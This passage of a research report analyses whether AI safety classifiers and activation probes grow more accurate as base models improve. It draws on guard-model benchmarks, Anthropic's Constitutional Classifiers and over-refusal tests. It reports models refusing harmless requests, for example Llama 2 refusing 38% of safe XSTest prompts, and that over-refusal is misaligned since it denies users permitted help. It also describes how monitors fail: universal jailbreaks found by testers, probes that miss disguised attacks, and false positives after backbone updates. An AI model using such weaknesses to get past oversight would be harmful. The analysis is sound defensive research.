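| Llama Guard 3 | 1B, 8B | 48.4, 73.1 | 52.9, 63.1 | 51.0, 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B | 49.4, 60.5 | 53.9, 59.0 | 50.4, 57.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 8B | 85.5, 88.4 | 71.8, 75.7 | 81.5, 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B, 8B | 83.5, 91.2 | 65.9, 82.6 | 68.7, 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B, 8B | 88.2, 88.3 | 76.6, 84.3 | 81.7, 86.1 |

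The larger model in each family scores higher in every comparison, but the gain on prompts ranges from almost nothing to 25 points. The three stronger families gain more on reasoning than on prompts. Most of the 18 models also scored lowest on reasoning, so size may help more when the task is difficult.

Scores often differ more between model families than between model sizes. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores far above Llama Guard 4, which has 12B parameters and gets 66.5 on prompts. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than the 8B Llama Guard 3, but scores lower on all three kinds of text.

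The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, found similar patterns in its own tests. On English prompts, the average F1 was 88.1 for the 0.6B model, 89.3 for 4B and 90.0 for 8B, so making the model 13 times as large closed about a sixth of the gap to a perfect score. On a test of toxic prompts in some 40 languages, the same increase raised F1 from 74.8 to 85.0, closing about 40% of the gap. The older ShieldGemma scored about the same on English prompts at 9B (70.4) and 27B (70.0), although the larger model did better on answers.

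Some of the apparent errors in these tests are disagreements about policy. Qwen3Guard can label a request "controversial", and the user decides whether to treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching the 8B model from strict to loose mode raised its F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, another test. Both changes were larger than the difference between the 0.6B and 8B models on either test in its better mode. The averages above use the better mode for each test, but a developer cannot choose the mode this way for real traffic.

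The Qwen Team's only table of precision by model size covers a side task, recognising whether a model's answer is a refusal. On the XSTest benchmark, precision was 89.2% for the 0.6B model, 90.7% for 4B and 87.5% for 8B. The 8B model therefore had the largest share of false positives among its flags, but the differences are small and the task was to detect refusals rather than harmful requests.

Public tests like these are also too small to measure the false-positive rates that matter in deployment. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues has about 860 harmless prompts. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the level Anthropic reports, would flag fewer than one of them on average. An improvement from 0.1% to 0.05% would halve the number of blocked users but would not be visible in the benchmark results.

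### Classifiers that reason before deciding

Classifiers can also improve by reasoning for longer, and some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained models of 1B, 3B and 8B on 127,000 examples containing 460,000 reasoning steps, then trained them further on difficult cases. Over 13 benchmarks, the 8B model's average F1 was 20.84 points higher than that of Llama Guard 3 at the same size, and 5.74 points higher than that of GPT-4o, a much more expensive general model prompted to reason step by step. GuardReasoner differs from Llama Guard 3 in both its reasoning and its training data, so that comparison does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

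Larger GuardReasoner models perform slightly better than smaller ones. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports F1 scores of 78.7 for the 1B version, 80.0 for 3B and 80.6 for 8B on the reasoning of other models. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that, on average across its tests on model answers, the 1B version caught 77.3% of harmful answers with an overall accuracy of 83.0%, while the 3B version caught 78.6% with an accuracy of 83.6%. If these averages came from a single pooled test, both versions would have wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless answers.

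OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a policy the developer writes in plain language, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares the model's two sizes with the general-purpose gpt-oss models, and again gives the results as F1 scores.

| Model | OpenAI moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 75.9 |
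| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8 | 81.0 |

The general-purpose 120b model is slightly better than the 20b one, but the gap disappears in the safeguard versions. Both tests are old and may contain enough questionable labels that no model can score much higher. A harder test might separate the two sizes. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that on OpenAI's internal test of applying multiple policies, the 120b safeguard model reached 46.3% accuracy and GPT-5 43.2%. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement.

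Reasoning takes time and computation because the classifier generates text before it decides. OpenAI says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning one. *introducing gpt oss safeguard* recommends reasoning where the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, where examples are scarce, or where delay matters less than the quality of the decision, which is often not true of a filter on live chat.

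OpenAI also uses this approach on its own products. According to Maginative, the company says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in recent launches. That figure covers all safety reasoning, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's estimates of how much its classifiers add to running costs, but it shows that OpenAI has been willing to use a lot of compute for safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* adds that new OpenAI models often launch with stricter policies and more compute for applying them. Users of a new model may therefore face the most capable checking and the broadest blocking at the same time.

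### Probes and the models they read

Probes take the guarded model's activations as input, so they are the classifiers that can benefit most directly when that model improves. If a stronger model's activations separate malware analysis from malware writing more clearly, a probe trained on them can be more accurate.

Wu and Wei (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, 2026) tested how classifier accuracy changes with model size on 20 open models with between 0.5B and 72B parameters. They built six datasets on subjects such as false statements, policy violations, harmful requests and jailbreaks. Existing datasets were too easy or too small, so they used pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one pair has a request about printing passable banknotes and a request about printing stage money.

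Their measure, probe error, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmless example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmful one. (It equals one minus the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC.) With a million training labels, the error followed a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at 1B, and α sets how quickly the error falls as N grows. For the Qwen2.5 models at spotting false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%. In other model families, a doubling cut it by between 7% and 24%. The law also fit the other five tasks, though it fit policy violations least closely, and Wu and Wei suspect that task's labels are noisy.

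Larger models also needed fewer labels. With D labels, the error was approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N),

where B is a constant for each family and task. The error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards the floor E(N). The 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor, while the 72B model needed 240. The newer Qwen3.5 family needed about an eighth as many labels as Qwen2.5 at the same size. This should help developers who have few examples of a new kind of misuse.

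These are the best available data on accuracy and model size, but they do not include false-positive rates at a fixed catch rate. The bell-curve model allows a rough conversion because it implies that AUROC = Φ(d'/√2). By this conversion, d' rises from 1.29 at 0.5B parameters to 2.25 at 72B. At a catch rate of 90%, the false-positive rate falls from about 50% to 17%, which is the direction the optimistic expectation predicts. Both rates are far higher than in deployment because the examples are deliberately difficult.

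If the power law holds, increasing model size alone is a slow way to remove the last few false positives. In the earlier calculation, d' had to rise from 5.00 to 5.84 to keep false positives steady when a miss was weighted ten times as heavily, which corresponds to an elevenfold fall in probe error. That would take a model roughly 60,000 times as large at Qwen2.5's rate of improvement, or about 450 times as large at the rate of Qwen3.5, the fastest-improving family. Nobody has tested the power law at such low errors, and models also improve through better training.

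On the same two tests as in the Gemini table above, the probe that Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind selected flagged 6.7% of hard negatives and caught 91.4% of attacks. Its estimated d' is 2.86, higher than for any of the three prompted models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did worse on some other tests, including a set of disguised attacks, of which it missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The team also tested a cascade, similar to the one in Anthropic's newer system, in which the probe sent the 8% of requests it was uncertain about to Flash. The cascade had the lowest estimated overall error, below that of the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. The team trained its cyber probes on only one Gemini model, so the study does not show whether a larger Gemini would give a better probe.

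Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, also found that a specialised probe could beat larger general models. They built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a 501B-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI. They set each classifier to flag at most 5% of the harmless agent sessions in a validation set, then counted how many harmful passages it caught in a separate test set. The probe caught 93.1%, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model given written instructions, caught 72.7%. They attribute the probe's advantage to its training on cyber misuse.

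The ranking changed in tests on single requests. At the same setting, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Under the bell-curve model, Kimi K3 was more accurate, with a d' of 2.58 against the probe's 2.37. A general model may do better on requests that differ from the probe's training data.

Better language models can also improve small classifiers, without making them larger or slower, by labelling their training data. Alfano and colleagues labelled each passage with several language model calls, far more work than a live classifier could do, and trained the probe on those labels. The Qwen Team labelled data with models of up to 235B parameters, then used a 32B model to correct the labels for guard models as small as 0.6B.

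However, updating the guarded model can raise an existing probe's false-positive rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The update shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, so AUROC barely changed in any of the comparisons, and a developer that checked only AUROC would miss the rise in false positives.

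In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target without any new labels. A developer therefore needs to at least recalibrate its probe after each model update, and probably needs to retrain it to benefit from the new model's improvements.

### Why classifiers may not keep pace

A separate classifier has to be cheap to run because it checks everyone's traffic, while the model it guards can be as large as customers will pay for. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the guarded one to monitor every exchange could double the cost. Developers therefore tend to build classifiers from small models, as Anthropic did with Claude Haiku. The largest base models may improve these classifiers only indirectly, through better labels or techniques that carry over to small models.

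Delay imposes a similar limit, even for probes. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same four processors as Beam, with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor, a 25% increase, reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. The probe needs little computation, but the system has to hold back each piece of text until the probe has scored it.

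Training data may be a bigger obstacle than money. General training makes a guarded model better at many tasks at once, whereas a classifier also needs examples that show the boundary between what a particular policy allows and what it prohibits. The 1B model in *ReasoningShield* starts from the same base model as GuardReasoner-1B and goes through similar stages of training, but its training data includes the reasoning of other models. On that kind of text it scores 87.5, against 78.7 for GuardReasoner-1B. Making GuardReasoner eight times as large added only 1.9 points. Alfano and colleagues also found that their probe was still improving at around a million labelled passages.

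New uses of AI keep creating kinds of text that existing classifiers have not seen. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on records of AI agents at work and on policies supplied at the time of the test. Models that did well on ordinary prompts often failed these tests. The team rewrote 1,000 safety cases, each as a conversation, an agent's record and several other formats, and retrained the 0.6B Qwen3Guard on them. Its average F1 rose by 45 points on the unfamiliar tests and barely changed on ordinary ones. On agent records, it came close to GPT-5.2. The original model's small size was evidently not the main reason it did poorly.

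Long inputs can cause many more false positives. One probe design that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 1.1% of ordinary short coding prompts. When the team embedded such prompts in large amounts of harmless code, typically more than 900,000 tokens, the probe flagged 82% of them. This design scores a text by its most suspicious tokens, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. Another design flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed 88% of the long attacks. Training on long examples fixed that problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The team's preferred designs handled long inputs much better without such training.

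Length seems to be a manageable problem if developers prepare for it. The probe on Beam flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some a million tokens long, at the setting that flagged about 5% of harmless sessions in the main test. But false positives could jump if a developer gives its model a longer memory or new tools without updating the classifier, however good the underlying models are.

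### The falling price of capability

Cost limits loosen over time because a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. In September 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary a lot with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

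If a developer always spent 1% as much on its classifier as on its guarded model, and the 13-fold rate applied to classification, the classifier would have the general ability that the guarded model had about 1.8 years earlier. At 5%, the lag would be about 1.2 years. A classifier whose budget stays a fixed share of the guarded model's would therefore keep improving, with a roughly constant lag.

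Whether that distance matters depends on what the classifier has to judge. Distinguishing a biology student's homework from a weapons request may not get harder as the guarded model improves, so a classifier that is two years behind will eventually do it well. Judging whether a long piece of security research is defensive could get harder, because the guarded model will produce work that its classifier is less able to interpret. Guarded models are still advancing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

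## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: two generations compared

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of two versions of the same safeguard, a year apart, with the second built partly from a newer Claude model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and Cunningham and colleagues described its successor in January 2026. Between the two papers, the headline refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, and the computation required fell even more steeply. The second paper also reports refusal rates for the systems in between, which suggest that most of the fall in refusals came before Anthropic changed either the design or the source model. If so, the overall drop is weaker evidence that better models reduce false positives.

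### The January 2025 system

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which subjects the classifier should block and which it should allow. In the version that Sharma and colleagues measured most fully, the blocked subjects all concerned chemical weapons, such as obtaining or producing the most tightly controlled agents. The allowed subjects included school chemistry, cooking and soap-making. They also included some plainly harmful subjects, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier was designed to detect only chemical weapons content.

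A version of Claude without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category. The team removed accidental refusals and made more examples by translating, paraphrasing and restyling the rest. It added harmless requests and answers from contractors, and used no customer conversations. The team trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this data, and the output classifier could stop an answer partway through.

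Adding training examples generated from the list of allowed subjects improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can apply a stricter threshold without flagging too much of it. In preliminary experiments, the team also reduced false positives by finding subjects that one version of the classifier flagged too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

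An earlier prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, was far stricter and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it for prize money. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

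The team then trained new classifiers on the CBRN rules. These refused about 1.74% of traffic, a 25-fold drop from the prototype, and stopped more of a sample of the recorded attacks. Refusals fell even though the new classifiers came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prototype. The team credits a longer list of allowed subjects, more training data, more varied rewriting, better training settings and recalibrated thresholds. It does not say how much each contributed, and recalibration alone could account for a lot. The robustness comparison is also biased towards the new classifiers, because the participants had designed their attacks against the old ones.

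A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test of the updated approach. Anthropic reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a chemical-weapons version, and that one of them found a universal jailbreak within the week. Lowering the refusal rate may have made the system somewhat less robust. However, the demonstration gave attackers immediate automated feedback on their answers, which a real attacker would not have.

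### What the 0.38% and the 23.7% measured

The published figures are for the version that screens for chemical-weapons content, which Sharma and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

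The increase comes from only 19 extra refusals, which is a small basis for a trend. Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant, and it calculated 95% confidence intervals with the standard formula for a proportion. If we assume that the unguarded model refused about 1% of conversations and that the two refusal rates are independent, the interval for the increase runs from just below zero to about 0.8 percentage points. That is probably too wide, because a classifier can only add to the model's own refusals. An interval based on the 19 extra refusals alone runs from about 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points.

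The team tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. On the public WildChat data, the limits were 5% of single requests and an increase of 0.5 points on longer conversations. These limits were much looser than those Anthropic used a year later.

The 23.7% compute overhead is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices per token. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average request was about 19,300 tokens (including any earlier conversation or attached text) and the average answer about 600. By those figures, requests account for roughly 97% of the classifiers' cost, so the cost depends mainly on which model reads them.

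### Larger classifiers and more training data

Sharma and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of model sizes, which most research on guard models lacks. They trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same settings and amount of data. At a fixed limit on false positives, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. With the model held fixed, more training data also improved the catch rate substantially, and a wider variety of rewritten examples generally helped.

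They then reversed the test, holding robustness constant and measuring false positives on chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these harmless questions, which supports the accuracy version of the expectation. The main reservation is that the team held robustness at only 20%, while the published system stopped over 95% of attacks. At such a lenient setting, the classifier flags only the most suspicious text. The trend probably holds at stricter settings, but it could be weaker or stronger.

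False positive rates also varied widely among chemistry questions. The published classifiers flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level one. In a separate test on 1,000 ordinary chats about chemistry, the guarded model itself declined 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. That 3.4% is about nine times the increase in refusals the classifiers caused in general traffic.

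Sharma and colleagues think the errors on difficult chemistry come mostly from the classifier's limited understanding, which a larger classifier could overcome. They write that one "can likely expect this overhead to decrease as models continue to improve". This prediction is about base models and is supported by an experiment, unlike Anthropic's later promises.

Two other results in the same paper suggest limits to the prediction. In the first, the specially trained Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions, even when Sonnet could reason first or see 32 examples. In the second, the team trained classifiers from three versions of Haiku and got the best results from the raw version, which Anthropic had not yet taught to act as an assistant. The team suspects that assistant training gives a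 model broader ideas of what is harmful, which conflict with the narrow policy the classifier has to apply. Some of the training that improves Claude as a product may therefore make it a worse starting point for a classifier.

### The January 2026 system, step by step

Cunningham and colleagues first rebuilt the 2025 design with CBRN rules, then changed it in three steps. Outside testers attacked each system for rewards of up to $35,000. The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand test queries. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

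| System | Compute cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and second stage | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The first step replaced the two separate classifiers with the exchange classifier, which reads the whole exchange. The team found that its existing input classifier could do this without special training. The rate of high-risk findings fell by about half. Compute use rose by half, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well, instead of the smaller model used in the rebuilt 2025 design.

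In the second step, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger classifier roughly three times its size. The team also built the stronger classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Together these changes cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, while the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities barely changed. No tester in the bug bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

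According to Cunningham and colleagues, the updated second-stage classifier alone accounts for a threefold saving. They attribute this to more efficient ways of running the newer model, so it may not result from the model's greater ability. The two-stage arrangement accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

**Probes.** The third step replaced the small classifier with a probe on the guarded model's activations. A probe that scores an answer as the model writes it can easily raise false alarms, because one odd token is enough to stop a harmless answer. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. It also penalized the probe heavily for confident false alarms, but hardly at all for passing the harmless opening of a harmful answer. Both changes made the probe more accurate.

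The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose attacks had not been used for training. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let through fewer attacks than the small classifier and nearly matched the one built from Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two ordinary classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

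In the final system, the probe watches all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the second stage. The score that decides whether to block an exchange is then

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

This system costs about an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade, and two changes account for the saving, based on the paper's other figures. The small first-stage classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, and the probe removes nearly all of that, which makes the system about 4.3 times cheaper. The second stage also handles 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which cuts the cost by another factor of 1.8. Multiplying the two factors gives about eight.

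The paper's headline saving of more than 40-fold is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four systems. Relative to the rebuilt 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% overhead from a year earlier was a share of the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cheaper model, so part of the percentage drop is due to Opus 4's higher cost.

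The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. The final system had only one finding in 198,000 queries, so the 95% interval for its rate runs from nearly zero to about 0.028 per thousand, and the top of that range is higher than the rate for the rebuilt 2025 design. The three newer systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The newer systems are probably more robust, but the margin is uncertain. For the last two systems, the team also replaced half of the forbidden questions, gave testers sample questions with marking guides, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably helped the testers, so the real improvement may be larger than the measured one.

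### Most of the fall came early

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system. The table lists that figure with the other refusal rates in the two papers.

| System | Source of the main classifier | Policy scope | Refusals on Claude traffic |
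|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN | about 44% |
| Improved version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CBRN | about 1.74% |
| Published 2025 system | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chemical weapons | 0.38-point increase |
| Rebuilt 2025 design | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CBRN | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CBRN | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Haiku 4.5 | CBRN | 0.036% |
| Probe and second stage | Claude Haiku 4.5 | CBRN | 0.050% |

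When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. About 93% of the percentage-point fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came before they changed the design or the source model. Refusals fell by about a third from the rebuilt design to the final system, but the final system refused more than the two systems before it.

The implied gain in accuracy depends on the starting rate. At a fixed catch rate of 99%, a fall from 0.38% to 0.05% corresponds to a rise in d' of about 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, while a fall from 0.073% to 0.05% corresponds to only about 0.1. The later systems probably also caught more attacks, which would mean a larger gain in accuracy, but a count of high-risk findings cannot be converted into a catch rate.

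Several differences could explain why the rebuilt 2025 design refused so much less than the published one. The most obvious is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, while the 2025 team tolerated false positives on up to 5% of single requests. The rebuilt design also covered more kinds of weapon, which would be expected to increase refusals, so policy scope cannot be the reason. Among the 2025 systems, the one with CBRN rules refused several times as much as the one that covered only chemical weapons.

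The two figures may also use different units. The 2025 figure is an increase in refusals over a sample of conversations, while the 2026 figure is the share of individual queries that the classifier flagged. If a typical conversation had five queries and flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would mean that about 0.25% of conversations contained a flag. The fall would then be about a third instead of 87%.

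The 0.05% also includes correct flags, although a chart in Cunningham and colleagues' appendix labels the same measure "False Positive Rate". If misuse were as common as in the earlier example of a million requests, the false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. When flag rates get this low, they no longer closely approximate the false-positive rate, so developers need people or better models to check a sample of flags.

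### How much a better base model explains

The main classifier's source model changed only once across the four systems in the 2026 paper, when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku. The refusal rate fell from 0.038% to 0.036% and high-risk findings fell from 0.0089 to 0.0088 per thousand queries, but both changes are too small to be meaningful.

Despite this result, the newer model, Haiku 4.5, may still have been better at classification. Anthropic introduced the two-stage cascade at the same time, and a cascade can miss attacks that its weaker first stage fails to pass on. Greater accuracy from Haiku 4.5 could have offset that loss. The paper doesn't report the test needed to check this, which would run Haiku 4.5 as a single exchange classifier against the same attacks.

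The refusal rate would largely fail to show a gain in accuracy, because the team set the rebuilt 2025 design, the exchange classifier and the second stage of the cascade, when used alone, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Refusal rates on real traffic still ranged from 0.036% to 0.073%, partly because that traffic differs from WildChat and partly because the systems screened users of different models. The rebuilt design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5.

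The exchange classifier is the best candidate for a real reduction in false positives. It was built from the same Haiku model as the rebuilt 2025 design and had the same target on WildChat, but it refused about half as much live traffic and had about half the rate of high-risk findings. An answer about a chemical is easier to judge when the classifier can see the question. Some of the gain may come from using a larger model to read answers, and some from the change of users, but none comes from the newer Haiku, which both designs used.

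The probe, however, may help to explain the rise in refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, because Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. They accepted the higher rate in return for a system that needed much less compute and was probably more robust. A developer that cared only about false positives might have kept the cascade.

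For cost, the division is clearer. The saving of about 43-fold between the exchange classifier and the final system breaks down as follows:

| Change | Approximate saving |
|---|---|
| Newer second-stage classifier and more efficient ways of running it | 3 times |
| Two stages instead of one | 1.8 times |
| Probe in place of the small first-stage classifier | 4.3 times |
| Fewer exchanges sent to the second stage | 1.8 times |

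Even if the newer source model deserved credit for the entire threefold saving, changes in design would account for the other factor of 14.

Better base models may have helped in ways this breakdown misses. Wu and Wei found that probes become more accurate as the model they read gets larger, so a probe on a 2023 model might have been too inaccurate for the job. Cunningham and colleagues did not compare probes on successive Claude models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

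The team also tested whether better labels would improve the probe. Labels from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku, worked about as well as the original labels from the synthetic data. Training on more than a quarter of the examples did not improve the probe either. The probe may be limited by what the examples cover. The team suggests reducing false positives further by generating training examples that teach the classifier exactly where the boundary should be, and improving classifiers more generally by using training data that looks more like real traffic.

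## How often successive models refuse harmless requests

Developers have published few comparable figures for successive classifiers, but more about the models themselves. Many system cards, the reports that accompany new models, report how often the model refuses harmless requests with no classifier attached. Like a classifier, the model has to separate dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous. If successive models do this better, classifiers built from them might too. Anthropic's most capable models now refuse very few harmless requests, but the downward trend has reversed more than once, and some of the reasons for the improvement don't apply to classifiers.

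### The alignment tax

The idea that safety training harms a model's abilities less as models grow goes back at least to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). The team trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. People compared pairs of answers, a "preference model" learned to predict which answer they would choose, and the assistant then learned to write answers that the preference model scored highly. After this training, the small models did worse on a wide range of standard language tests, a loss the team called an alignment tax. The two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did as well as before or better.

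This result is about lost ability on other tasks, and it doesn't show that large models refuse fewer harmless requests. The same paper has a more relevant result about preference models, which resemble classifiers because they read an answer and score it. When the team trained preference models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the two goals conflicted. Larger preference models did better on both at once, and the exact proportions of the mixture affected them less. That supports the accuracy version of the expectation. But a preference model is used during training, so a developer can make it large without adding to the cost of each user's request.

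### Harmless requests that look harmful

To measure over-refusal, test designers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because almost no model declines a plainly harmless request such as one for a pasta recipe. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 of these by hand for *XSTest*, covering ten types. Some use a violent word innocently, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Others ask about historical events or fictional characters. The test also includes 200 similarly worded prompts that are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

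Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright with its default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation) and 14% without it. The model was the same in both cases, so the instructions alone made it more cautious.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that kept the alarming tone, then had several other models vote on whether each result was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. For a harder subset of about 1,000, they kept prompts that several leading models of the time had refused. That choice favours later models, whose refusals played no part in the selection. Some of the improvement on the hard subset since 2024 would probably have appeared even if newer models refused just as many harmless requests, but different ones.

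Newer tests are closer to the subjects that safety classifiers cover. For *FORTRESS* (2025), Knight, Deshpande and colleagues at the data company Scale AI paired 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety with harmless counterparts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *FalseReject*, a set of 16,000 harmless requests that sound alarming, in 44 categories, and found that over-refusal persisted across the 29 models they tested.

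### The trade-off between the two errors

Cui and colleagues also ranked the models they tested by how many harmful requests they rejected and by how many harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of almost 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match), so in 2024 the models that rejected more harmful requests usually rejected more harmless ones too. A simple explanation from signal detection theory is that the models were about equally good at telling the two kinds of request apart, and their developers had chosen different thresholds for refusing.

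If some developers have since built more accurate models, the correlation should have weakened. *FORTRESS* gives mixed evidence that it has. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14 out of 100 but an over-refusal score of 22, the highest in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 for risk and 1.4 for over-refusal, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 and 0.06. These three models still seem to reflect a single trade-off between safety and over-refusal. However, OpenAI's o1 scored 22 for risk and 5.2 for over-refusal, so its risk score was about eight points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but its over-refusal score was about three-quarters lower. Knight and colleagues picked out these four from 26 models, and four striking cases can't show how strong the correlation is overall.

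### Anthropic's figures since 2025

Anthropic has published the longest run of figures. In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, it reported that Opus 4.1, released that August, refused 0.13% of harmless requests, Sonnet 4.5, released in September, refused 0.05%, and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%. The newest and most capable of the three refused the most. The extra refusals were mainly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic's classifiers also screen the first two subjects.

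The 2026 cards describe the test in more detail. The prompts are sensitive but appropriate to answer, and they cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic turns off its production safeguards while running them. A matching set of harmful prompts measures how often the model avoids helping with the harm. Anthropic runs both sets through its API for software developers with no system prompt, and again with the system prompt of its Claude.ai app.

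The table takes each model's figures from the latest Anthropic card that includes them. The cards used are the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June; the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July; and the September card for Fable 5.1. The models are listed roughly in order of release.

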